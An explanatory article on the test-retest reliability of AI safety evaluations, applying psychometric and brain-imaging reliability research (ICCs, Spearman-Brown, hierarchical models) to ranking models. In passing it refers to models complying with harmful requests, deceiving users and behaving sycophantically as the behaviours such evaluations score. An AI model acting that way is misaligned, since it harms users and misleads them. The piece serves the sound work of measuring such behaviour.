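# Test-retest reliability of AI safety evaluations: how many prompts, runs and models it takes to measure one model

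## Group averages, individual differences and the measures of reliability

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same subject under the same conditions. Psychologists and medical researchers worked out most of the theory, for questionnaires, reaction-time tasks and scanners. The theory also applies to language models, because developers publish safety scores and readers compare one model's score with another's.

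A safety evaluation is a set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures how often a model behaves unsafely. A simple one might consist of 200 requests for help with something harmful, and the score would be the percentage of requests with which the model complies. A run is one complete pass through the 200 requests, with freshly sampled answers. The answers differ between runs because a language model picks each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how far these picks may stray from the most likely continuation, and a number called the seed starts the random choices. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as compliance. If an evaluator also measures how often the model deceives users and how often it flatters them, the scores together form the model's profile.

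Suppose the model complies with 24 of the 200 requests in the first run and 30 in the second, which moves its score from 12% to 15%. A rival model that scores 14% would look less safe than this one after the first run and safer after the second. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that models trained to follow instructions often switch between refusing a harmful prompt and complying with it when the seed or the temperature changes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports experiments in which sampling the same safety prompts many times changed how the models compared with one another.

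### Two meanings of "reliable"

An evaluator can use such scores to test whether an effect exists on average, for example whether a new kind of safety training lowers compliance across models. The evaluator can also test whether individual models keep the same ranking when measured again. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) points out that psychologists use the word "reliable" in both cases. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks individuals consistently.

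A task can reliably produce an effect in the group average and still be unreliable at measuring how individuals differ. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Every attempt to replicate the effect in a large multi-laboratory project succeeded. Yet when Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart, the size of a student's Stroop effect had a retest reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other, where 1 is perfect. For a similar task, in which people report the direction of an arrow flanked by distracting arrows, the figures were 0.40 and 0.57.

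*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) connects the same problem in brain imaging to a division that the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1957. Experimenters treat variation between people as error and try to minimise it, while researchers of individual differences want to measure it. A task that experimenters have refined for decades to produce the same effect in everybody may therefore be poor at telling people apart, partly because of that refinement.

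### True scores, noise and their ratio

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, starts from the assumption that every observed score is a true score plus an error. For the 200 harmful requests, a model's true score is the compliance rate it would average over an endless series of runs. Nobody can observe it directly. Across a panel, meaning the set of models against which an evaluator compares any one model, the true scores differ by some amount, and the between-model variance expresses how much. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 4 points is a variance of 16.) The rerun noise is the variance in a model's score when the same prompts are run again. Reliability is then

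reliability = between-model variance / (between-model variance + rerun noise)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the models. A value of 0 means the scores differ only because of noise, and a value of 1 means there is no noise. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates the ratio with six imaginary patients whose spines bend by different angles. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors have a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43.

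True scores are unknown in real data, so researchers estimate the ratio from repeated measurements, usually with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In the basic form that Hedge and colleagues give, the ICC is the variance between individuals divided by the sum of that same variance, the error variance and any variance between sessions, such as that caused by everybody improving the second time. Other forms treat the variance between sessions differently.

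Reliability depends on both the instrument and the population being measured, because the formula includes the spread of true scores. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the example of a bathroom scale that correctly shows a brick to be heavier than a feather but should not be used in a brick factory to track small differences between bricks. Similarly, an evaluation that easily separates a model with no safety training from a heavily trained one may fail to separate five successive releases from one developer, even though the noise in each score is the same. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the amount of noise "absolute reliability" and the ratio of true-score variance to total variance "relative reliability", and blames much confusion on researchers who think of the first while calculating the second. A noise variance of 30 gives a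 relative reliability of 0.87 if the true scores have a variance of 200, and 0.14 if they have a variance of 5.

### Twelve models before and after a change

A worked example shows how much the two questions can differ. A developer applies the same change, such as an extra round of safety training, to twelve models, and an evaluator measures each model's compliance rate before and after. The rate falls by an average of 5 percentage points. The true effects vary little between models, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the noise in each measured effect has a standard deviation of 4 points.

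The variances add, so the measured effects have a variance of 1 + 16 = 17. The standard error of their mean is √(17/12) = 1.19 points, which is the typical distance between the average of twelve such effects and the average the evaluator is trying to estimate. Dividing the mean effect by its standard error gives a t statistic of 5 / 1.19, or about 4.2. With twelve models, a t statistic beyond 2.2 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the group effect is clear.

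The reliability of the individual effects is 1/17, or about 0.06, so about 94% of the variance among the twelve measured effects is noise. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise and ranked the models again by improvement, the second ranking would bear very little relation to the first. For a model with a measured improvement of 9 points, well above the average of 5, the best estimate of the true improvement is 5 + 4/17, or about 5.2 points, assuming normal distributions.

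Krajcsi explains that this is not a contradiction, because the test of the mean depends on the sum of the two variances while reliability depends on their ratio. Exchanging the two standard deviations, so that the true effects vary by 4 points and the noise by 1, leaves the sum at 17 and t at 4.2 but raises reliability from 0.06 to 16/17, or 0.94. If both standard deviations are 4 instead, reliability is 0.5 and t drops to about 3.1. Real differences between models therefore make it easier to rank them but harder to estimate their average precisely.

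Subtraction makes reliability worse because each measured effect is the difference between two scores and carries the noise of both. A noise variance of 16 in the effect could come from a variance of 8 in each score. If the twelve models' true compliance rates had a standard deviation of 10 points before the change, the reliability of those scores would be 100/108, or 0.93. The same evaluation would then rank the models very well by how often they comply, but could hardly rank them by how much they changed. Hedge and colleagues found a smaller drop in reliability in the arrow task. In their first group, response times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, and the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40.

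Noise still harms group research. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* objects to several published statements that low reliability matters only for differences between individuals, and the arithmetic supports the objection. Without noise, t in the example would be about 17. The group effect was still detectable because it was large compared with the noise, but an effect of 1 point would have gone undetected.

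### Retesting, splitting and averaging

Measuring test-retest reliability in the strict sense means scoring the same models on two occasions and comparing the scores. For language models, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes this consistency across repeated administrations from consistency across paraphrased prompts. A model can score consistently when the same prompts are repeated but not when they are reworded. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns that the retest figure also includes the effects of anything that changed between the two occasions. If the provider updated the model between runs, or the evaluator switched judges, those changes count as noise.

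Split-half reliability needs only one occasion. The evaluator divides the material in two, for instance into the odd-numbered and even-numbered requests, scores each model on both halves, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. When the halves are runs or prompts of a safety evaluation, the corrected result may be called split-run reliability. It needs correcting because each half is only half as long as the full evaluation, and a shorter evaluation is noisier. The correction is a case of the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If one measurement has a reliability of ICC, the average of n comparable measurements has a reliability of

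n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC)

For two halves that correlate at 0.6, n is 2 and the full-length reliability is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75.

Averaging helps because the noise varies between runs while the true score stays the same. The random errors partly cancel, so the noise variance in an average of n runs is one nth of that in a single run, and the between-model variance does not change. Dividing the noise variance by n in the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula again, rearranged.

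Adding items or repetitions raises reliability quickly at first and then more slowly. In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200. Elsewhere in the chapter, a single graded answer has a reliability of about 0.09, but 100 such answers bring it to 0.91. For the individual effects in the twelve-model example, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 16), where n is the number of repetitions of the full before-and-after comparison. Reliability would reach 0.5 with 16 repetitions, 0.8 with 64 and 0.9 with 144.

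These forecasts assume that each added measurement is as good as the earlier ones and that all their errors are independent. Poorly written extra prompts will raise reliability less than the formula predicts, and an error that recurs identically in every run will not average out.

### How high is high enough

Several sets of cutoffs are in circulation, and they disagree.

| Source of the cutoffs | Values |
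|---|---|
| Cicchetti and Sparrow (1981), as Elliott and colleagues report them | below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.60 fair; 0.60 to 0.75 good; above 0.75 excellent; above 0.80 for clinical use |
| Nunnally, as Matheson reports him | basic research: 0.7 the lowest acceptable, 0.8 adequate; important decisions: 0.9 the minimum, 0.95 adequate |
| Koo and Li | below 0.5 poor; 0.5 to 0.75 moderate; 0.75 to 0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

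A reliability of 0.7 is thus "good" in the first row and only "moderate" in the last. Elliott and colleagues also recommend 0.9 for interpreting an individual's score. They give no source for the number, but it matches the minimum that the psychometrician Jum Nunnally set for decisions about individuals. *The development of a new measure of quality of life*, on a questionnaire for teenagers with diabetes, cites that minimum alongside his 0.8 for comparing groups.

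All of these cutoffs are conventions. Koo and Li write that "there are no standard values for acceptable reliability using ICC", and *A standard for test reliability in group research* finds no convincing standard for group research either, only citations of Nunnally and appeals to common practice. Matheson attributes part of the disagreement to differences in what people were measuring. The more lenient cutoffs come from retests of psychological questionnaires, where a person may have changed between tests, and he considers them unsuitable when the true value is expected to stay constant. The stricter cutoffs would therefore seem to apply to a language model whose weights and settings have not changed.

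The demand for 0.9 has at least some basis in arithmetic. The typical error in one score equals the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). At 0.9, that is still almost a third of the standard deviation. For a panel whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, Stanford AIMS Lab calculates an error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval of roughly 3.2 points either side of each model's score, so models closer together than that may well swap ranks on a rerun. Koo and Li add that the estimated ICC is uncertain, and advise researchers to judge reliability by the ICC's confidence interval. They suggest measuring at least 30 varied subjects, which is more than many panels of models contain.

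### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users think it measures. Low reliability limits validity because noise weakens the correlation between the score and any other measure. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the twelve-model example, the expected correlation between the measured individual effects and any other measure is at most about 0.24, even if the other measure captures the same improvement without error.

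High reliability doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly consistent. Similarly, a highly reliable benchmark may be measuring how much of it leaked into a model's training data. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could follow a story character's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story lay *on* a box instead of *in* it. Someone who reran only the first version could have found the same high score each time and concluded that GPT-4 understood beliefs. Lin also reports that some models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. This looks like response bias, a tendency to pick certain answers because of their form or position, regardless of the question, and this tendency can be very stable.

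Judges have stable faults as well. A judge might count every answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the answer then supplies the harmful instructions. A model that habitually answered this way would receive a low compliance score in every run, and a second judge with the same fault would agree with the first. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about judges that favour whichever of two answers they see first. More runs do not correct such faults. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the order bias, because the judge then reverses its preference. To detect the apology fault, an evaluator would have to compare a sample of the verdicts with those of people who had read the answers to the end.

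## What retest studies of brain imaging found

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. During a scan, a person alternates between two conditions of a task, such as looking at emotional faces and geometric shapes. Researchers subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in the other and average the difference, called a contrast, over a region of interest. For faces and shapes, this region is usually the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to possible threats. Each person gets one number per scan. If the researchers scan the same people again weeks or months later, they can calculate an ICC from the two sets of numbers.

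The design resembles rerunning a safety evaluation, with people in place of the models in a panel, task trials in place of prompts, and scans in place of runs. Imaging researchers made a mistake that is easy to repeat with safety scores. They used tasks that consistently activate a brain region in the average person to study how people differ, for instance in their risk of anxiety or depression.

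### Eleven tasks and two scans

An earlier review, cited in *The YOUth cohort study*, found a mean ICC of 0.50 across 13 imaging studies from 2001 to 2009. Elliott and colleagues searched more widely and found 56 articles with 1,146 ICCs for 66 tasks, from just over a thousand people. They divided these into 90 substudies, each with its own sample, task and interval between scans. In the 77 substudies that reported every ICC calculated, the mean was 0.397, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.46. More than half of the values were below 0.40, the usual cutoff for "poor" reliability. The other 13 substudies reported only ICCs that passed some threshold, and their mean was 0.705.

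Selection can have such a large effect because the samples were small, averaging about 20 people in the substudies with full reporting. If the true ICC is 0.40, most estimates from 20 people scanned twice will fall between 0 and 0.7. An author who calculates ICCs for a dozen regions and reports only the highest few will therefore seem to have found several dependable measures. An evaluator who tries a dozen safety measures on a panel of 20 models and reports only the most reliable would make the same error.

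The average covers many kinds of task, and some of the scanners and methods of analysis were out of date, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer datasets. In the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study, 45 people had repeated seven tasks after an average of 140 days. In the Dunedin Study, which has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since their birth in 1972 and 1973, 20 members had repeated four tasks after an average of 79 days. All eleven tasks activated their target regions at the group level, but the ICCs of those regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485, with a mean of about 0.27. Only a language task rose above "poor". The averages were still below 0.40 in both datasets when the researchers drew each region around the group's peak of activity instead of following anatomical boundaries.

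Measurements of brain anatomy in the same people were far more stable. Average cortical thickness had an ICC of 0.95 in one dataset and 0.94 in the other, and total surface area exceeded 0.99 in both. The thickness of individual regions of cortex was a little less reliable, averaging 0.89 and 0.85. Elliott and colleagues therefore blame the practice of borrowing tasks from group experiments, not the scanner. They caution against firm conclusions about any one task because their samples of 20 and 45 are too small, and correlations only begin to stabilize at around 150 observations.

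Reliability was even lower in a much larger sample of children. *Reliability and Stability Challenges in ABCD Task fMRI Data* (Kennedy, Harms and colleagues, 2021) used scans from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, whose participants performed three tasks at age nine or ten and again two years later. More than 7,700 children had usable data for each task at the first visit, and more than 4,200 at the second. In the regions that the tasks usually activate, the mean ICC was 0.078 between two consecutive five-minute runs and 0.054 between the two visits.

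Chance cannot explain such low values in a sample of thousands, but fidgeting explains some of the low reliability. Reliability was still poor among the quarter of children who moved least, but it was about three times as high as among the quarter who moved most. The children were also growing up between visits, which makes the two-year figure hard to compare with a retest of adults, but this cannot explain the low agreement between two runs on the same day.

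### Why strong group effects can rank people poorly

Hedge and colleagues observed the same pattern without a scanner. They tested seven classic tasks, including the Stroop and arrow tasks, and the retest reliabilities of the main effects ranged from 0 to 0.82. In one task, students saw a large letter made up of small letters and had to name either the large letter or the small ones. On average, they were faster with the large letter by about the same amount in each session, but the reliability of this advantage across students was 0.

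This can happen even when the measurements are precise. In the first group of students, the typical error was 24 milliseconds for a student's response time on the easy trials of the arrow task, and only 15 milliseconds for the arrow effect (the slowdown caused by distracting arrows). Yet the effect was less reliable, at 0.40 compared with 0.74 for response time. If we ignore practice between sessions, these figures imply that the students' true response times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds and their true arrow effects about 12. Subtracting one condition from the other removed most of the differences between fast and slow students.

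For comparison, the same students filled in a questionnaire on impulsiveness designed to detect differences between people. Its five scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91. Some of the experimental tasks were also reliable. The measure of mistaken key presses when a "no-go" letter appeared had a reliability of 0.76 in two separate groups. The highest reliability among the tasks, 0.82, was for a measure of errors in the letter task, and it dropped to 0.74 without one unusual student. A task can therefore produce a strong average effect and also measure individuals reliably, but researchers have to check the reliability separately. Elliott and colleagues cite Fröhner and colleagues (2019) for the same warning about imaging.

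Brain regions with stronger group activation tended to be more reliable in the ABCD data, where the strength of activation and the ICC correlated at 0.53 across regions. Measurements from a region that does not respond to the task are mostly noise. But strong activation does not guarantee reliability. *Test-Retest Reliability of Neural Correlates of Response Inhibition and Error Monitoring*, a study of a task in which people must cancel a movement at short notice, found only a modest relationship between the two, and some highly active regions had low reliability.

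This distinction also affects how many people a study needs. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* concludes that a single laboratory can often detect differences between conditions in the same people, but that studying differences between people requires large collaborative datasets or more powerful methods.

### More trials, longer scans and more people

The Stroop data of Hedge and colleagues illustrate how much extra trials can raise reliability. Each student completed 240 trials per condition in each session, in five blocks. With only one block from each session, or 48 trials per condition, the students' Stroop effects correlate at about 0.10 between sessions. Researchers who used this short version would have concluded that the Stroop effect hardly distinguishes people. With all five blocks, the correlation is 0.55. (This is an ordinary correlation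 for both groups of students together, so it differs slightly from the ICCs.)

Elliott and colleagues recommend longer scans for the same reason. They cite Gratton and colleagues (2018) and their own 2019 work as evidence that long scans reliably measure functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. *The YOUth cohort study* cites a review of 25 studies in which single connections had an average reliability of just 0.29. For scans taken during tasks, Elliott and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that longer scans help, from Gordon and colleagues (2017).

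More trials and more people have different effects, and a calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Suppose that people's true Stroop effects have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. One pair of trials, with a matching and a mismatching word, gives a very noisy estimate of a person's effect, with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds around the true value. The variance between people is then 100 and the variance between trial pairs is 40,000. With n people and k pairs each,

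variance of the group average = 100/n + 40,000/(n·k)

reliability of one person's effect = 100 / (100 + 40,000/k)

The number of people does not appear in the second formula.

| Design | Standard error of the group average | Reliability of individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 100 pairs each | 5.0 ms | 0.20 |
| 40 people, 100 pairs each | 3.5 ms | 0.20 |
| 20 people, 200 pairs each | 3.9 ms | 0.33 |
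| 40 people, 200 pairs each | 2.7 ms | 0.33 |
| 20 people, 1,600 pairs each | 2.5 ms | 0.80 |

For the group average, doubling the trials per person helps almost as much as doubling the people. *Hyperbolic trade-off* (2022) reports the same near-equivalence in real imaging data, where trials vary much more than people do, and finds that increasing both works better than adding people alone. The title refers to the curve that connects equally precise designs, which is roughly a hyperbola because precision depends mainly on the number of people multiplied by the number of trials per person while trial noise dominates. The near-equivalence ends once each person has so many trials that the first term, 100/n, becomes the larger one.

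A researcher measuring individual effects can't make up for too little data per person by scanning more people, because scanning another 20 people reveals nothing more about the first 20. Similarly, an evaluator can estimate a panel's average compliance rate more precisely by adding models, but can reduce the noise in one model's score only by collecting more answers from that model.

Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, studied the balance between scan time and sample size for a third purpose, predicting a person's traits from a scan. They trained statistical models to predict 76 characteristics, such as general cognitive ability, using nine datasets. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy rose with the logarithm of total scan time (the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person), and it made little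 difference whether the extra minutes came from more people or longer scans.

Beyond that point, adding people improved predictions more than lengthening scans. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive ability was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes instead raised it only to 0.40. Much as in the first formula above, some of the uncertainty in a prediction shrinks only with the number of people, and the rest shrinks with the number of people multiplied by the scan time, so longer scans reduce only the second part.

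Longer scans can still save money, because every new participant adds recruitment and other fixed costs. Ooi and colleagues calculate that 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average and saved 22% compared with 10-minute scans, although the best length was shorter when participants performed a task. They recommend at least 30 minutes, since scanning for too long wastes less money than scanning too briefly. *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies*, a commentary on the work, notes that several earlier studies focused on reliability had recommended shorter scans. Brenden Tervo-Clemmens, a researcher who was not involved, says in The Transmitter's *Longer fMRI brain scans boost reliability but only to a point* that the field already knew five minutes was too little, but that few large studies had quantified the effect of scan length. Although that article's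 title refers to reliability, Ooi and colleagues measured prediction accuracy, so their 30 minutes is not a threshold for a reliable individual score.

### Noise and real change

A low retest ICC can also mean that the people changed. Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2023), in *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*, tested this explanation by scanning 30 teenage girls every month for ten months while they looked at fearful and calm faces. As in other studies, the differences between the girls were unstable from month to month. But the signal was more consistent within a single scan than between scans, and monthly fluctuations within the same girl explained almost half of the variance at individual points in the brain. Some of these fluctuations coincided with changes in mood, sleep and stressful events. Flournoy and colleagues say the responses may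 reflect a girl's current state more than any lasting difference between her and the others, but they describe their evidence for this as suggestive. Even within a scan, consistency was modest.

Other tasks show a similar gap. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task*, which examined how cues associated with rewards influence people's choices, found split-half ICCs of at least 0.47 within a session, many of them above 0.60, but the retest ICCs of the contrasts between conditions were below 0.40. In the stop-signal study mentioned above, reliability within a session was also generally higher than reliability between sessions and predicted it poorly, so a researcher could not have identified the stable regions from a single visit.

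A high split-half figure therefore cannot show that a score will be the same in three months. A language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of a person's poor night's sleep, so if its answers agree well within one day's runs but poorly from month to month, the likelier cause is one of the changes mentioned earlier, such as an update or a different judge.

### The dispute over a single average

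The psychologist Philip Kragel and colleagues disputed the pessimistic reading of these numbers in a commentary, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*. They argued that Elliott and colleagues had relied on small samples, particular kinds of task and an outdated way of summarising the signal, which was to average it across a brain region. Averaging gives every point in the region the same weight, whereas a multivariate measure uses different weights for different points, fitted by computer so that the weighted sum tracks a mental state as closely as possible.

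Their main example was pain. Several of them also contributed to *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, by Han, Ashar and colleagues, which examined one such weighted pattern in 295 people from eight studies. According to the commentary, multivariate measures of pain and of responses to emotional pictures had short-term ICCs above 0.75. The meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues also contains some support for the objection. Kennedy and colleagues point out that its average reliability for individual tasks ranged from −0.02 for a memory task to 0.87 for a task with painful stimulation.

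Kragel and colleagues also questioned whether every use of fMRI requires stable differences between people. A researcher may only want to know whether a mental state is present, such as whether someone is looking at a face or a shape. They called consistency in this sense "task reliability" and found it excellent over about four months in the same Human Connectome Project data that had produced the low ICCs.

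In their reply, the meta-analysts agreed that no single figure can describe every task-fMRI measure, as they had written in the original article. They rejected the suggestion that they had studied obsolete measures, because about half of the ICCs they had found came from the previous five years and large projects were still collecting data with the same kinds of task. They also argued that success at telling faces from shapes, which was part of the commentary's evidence, does not show that differences between people are stable, because it compares conditions within people.

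The two sides also disagreed about medical tests. The commentary had used COVID-19 tests as an example of a useful measure that does not need high retest reliability, since a person's infection comes and goes. In the reply, the authors argued that such a test should stay positive for as long as the person is infected, and that the retest interval should match the period over which the true state is stable. They conceded, however, that they should have explained that by "biomarker" they meant a lasting characteristic that could help predict later illness.

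On the evidence each side presented, their main claims can both be true. The commonly used region averages were unreliable for comparing people, but some weighted patterns were reliable. A mean reliability of 0.397 is therefore a good reason to check a particular measure, though it is a poor estimate of how reliable that measure is. The same would apply to an average over many safety benchmarks.

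### Modelling the noise in single trials

Some statisticians argue that the usual calculation underestimates how stable people are. Researchers normally average each person's trials and then calculate the ICC from the averages. This discards information about how much the trials varied and counts any trial noise left in the averages as instability in the person. A hierarchical model instead uses the individual trials to estimate together the variation between trials, between sessions for the same person, and between people. It can then estimate how strongly people's effects in the two sessions would correlate if each person had completed an unlimited number of trials.

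In the example with 20 people and 100 trial pairs each, the ordinary reliability of the observed scores was 0.20. The correlation between people's true effects in the two sessions would still be 1 if nobody's true effect changed. Researchers can use a hierarchical model to estimate that correlation from the same data. The model also moves each person's estimated effect towards the group average, by more when the trials are noisier.

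The Stroop data of Hedge and colleagues show the benefit of a hierarchical model. With one block per session, the ordinary correlation between sessions was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.36. That interval excludes even 0.55, the ordinary correlation from the full data. A hierarchical model of the same single block puts the correlation at 0.31, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.82. This estimate is much less precise, but its interval better reflects the uncertainty because it includes 0.72, the model's estimate from the full data.

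Hierarchical models do not always raise the estimate of retest reliability by much. *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* applied one to a card game that psychologists use to study risky decisions. The ordinary estimate was 0.37 and the model's was 0.41, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.69.

*Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* (Freund, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with the weighted patterns that Kragel and colleagues favour. The 27 participants performed a Stroop task in six scans of more than 200 trials each, three for the test and three for a retest, typically about seven months later. The researchers divided the cortex into 400 regions and first averaged the signal within each one. Three regions had a retest reliability above 0.7 by the ordinary method, compared with 186 when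 the researchers used the most likely value from a hierarchical model.

Most of those 186 estimates were very uncertain. In only 39 of the 400 regions did the model give a probability above 95% that reliability was greater than zero. Using weighted patterns instead of simple averages raised that number to 80, because the weights suppressed some of the variation between trials. Freund and colleagues therefore recommend using the model and weighted patterns together. Even then, with six scans per person, it remained unclear in 320 regions whether the differences between people were stable at all.

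## Deciding what is being measured: a model, a prompt or a group of models

In the imaging studies, the ICC measured how well a scan could tell people apart. To apply the same formula to safety scores, an evaluator must first decide what replaces the people. If models replace them, the other parts of the two designs correspond roughly as follows.

| Brain imaging | Safety evaluation | Where the comparison fails |
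|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | Copies of a model are exact, related models are not independent, and a provider can change a model between sessions |
| Scan session | Run | A run leaves no memory, practice or fatigue behind |
| Trial | Prompt | A model can meet the same prompt many times as if it were new |
| Brain region | Safety measure | One scan can record many regions at once, while each safety measure usually needs its own prompts and scoring rule |
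| Scan time | Number of sampled answers | People fidget and tire in a long scan, while extra answers only cost money |

Some of these differences help the evaluator. A frightening face surprises a person less in the second scan than in the first, but a language model with fixed weights starts every new conversation in the same state. An evaluator can therefore give it the same prompt a thousand times without weakening the effect, as long as each trial is a new conversation. Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that by the end of a long session a model may contradict its earlier answers to identical questions.

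Exact copies of a model are more likely to mislead, because a thousand answers describe only that one model, however many copies produced them. Lin gives the example of researchers who treat 1,000 answers as 1,000 participants and get confidence intervals that are much too narrow. In the earlier formula for a group average, collecting more answers from one model raises k, the number of trials per person, while n, the number of people, stays at 1.

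### Related models and changing models

Models from one family resemble one another, since a developer may train several sizes on much the same data or build each release from the last. Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that n related species usually carry less information than n independent ones, and in extreme cases only as much as one. For a panel made up of equal-sized families, the effective number of models for estimating the panel's average is

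number of models / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

where m is the number of models in each family and r is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. If r is 0.8, twelve models in three families of four count as 12/3.4, or about 3.5 independent models.

To account for resemblance within language families, *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's value into a part that its whole family shares and a part of its own. An evaluator could split models' scores in the same way, by developer, to find out whether an evaluation separates developers, the models of one developer, or both. The linguistic analysis found that two grammatical features go together across families, but could not determine whether they also do so within a family. Similarly, deception and flattery scores might rise together across developers but not among one developer's models.

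A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Lin writes that evidence of reliability "expires with each new version", although the change may be small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire, for example, stayed stable for about four months across two versions. A retest of the service that customers use under a given name should detect the effects of updates, but an evaluator who wants to describe one particular set of weights cannot retest it using an updated model, because that is a different object. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends recording the version and date, archiving the raw answers, and preferring models with openly available weights.

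### The object of measurement

The object of measurement is the thing whose differences the scores should detect. Variance between objects counts as signal, and variance that could change their ranking counts as error. The same data can therefore have very different reliabilities depending on the object, so readers can't interpret an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) unless its author names the object.

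Suppose two models always comply with the same 24 of 200 harmful requests and always refuse the other 176. If the prompts are being measured, reliability is 1, because every run separates the same 24 from the other 176. If the models are being measured, the between-model variance is 0 because both score 12% in every run, so no number of reruns will rank one above the other.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a large gap of this kind in a leaderboard of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that runs the model and connects it to the tools. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of the rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another, which is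 a real difference to someone choosing an agent but counts as error when ranking models regardless of scaffold.

Safety scores can also depend on which model is paired with which scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), one scaffold split each question into parts and sent them to the model in separate calls. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

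The word "model" also needs a definition, since Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole configuration as the object of measurement, including the information and time that an agent receives. Studies of automated grading may treat differences between language models purely as error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, measures a combination of a scoring item and an observation.

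### When the questions are the objects

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated ICCs for AI agents but treated the questions as the objects of measurement. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that may require reasoning, calculation or tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require information from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times. The ICCs ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES.

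They calculated a separate ICC for each agent, dividing the variance between questions by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The "subjects" are therefore the questions. A high value means that the questions' differences in difficulty for that agent are large compared with the variation in its repeated answers. It does not mean that GAIA can distinguish between two agents, because the formula uses only one agent's answers.

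Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This can be misleading, even in their own results. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while the newer GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.629, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But GPT-5's answers to the same question varied more, with a variance of about 0.09, compared with about 0.04 for GPT-4o, when calculated from the reported figures. GPT-4o had the lower ICC because it failed almost every question, so the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it.

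A very safe model would have a low ICC for the same reason. If it complied with each of 200 harmful requests 2% of the time, the ICC across requests would be 0, although its overall score would nearly always fall between 0% and 4%.

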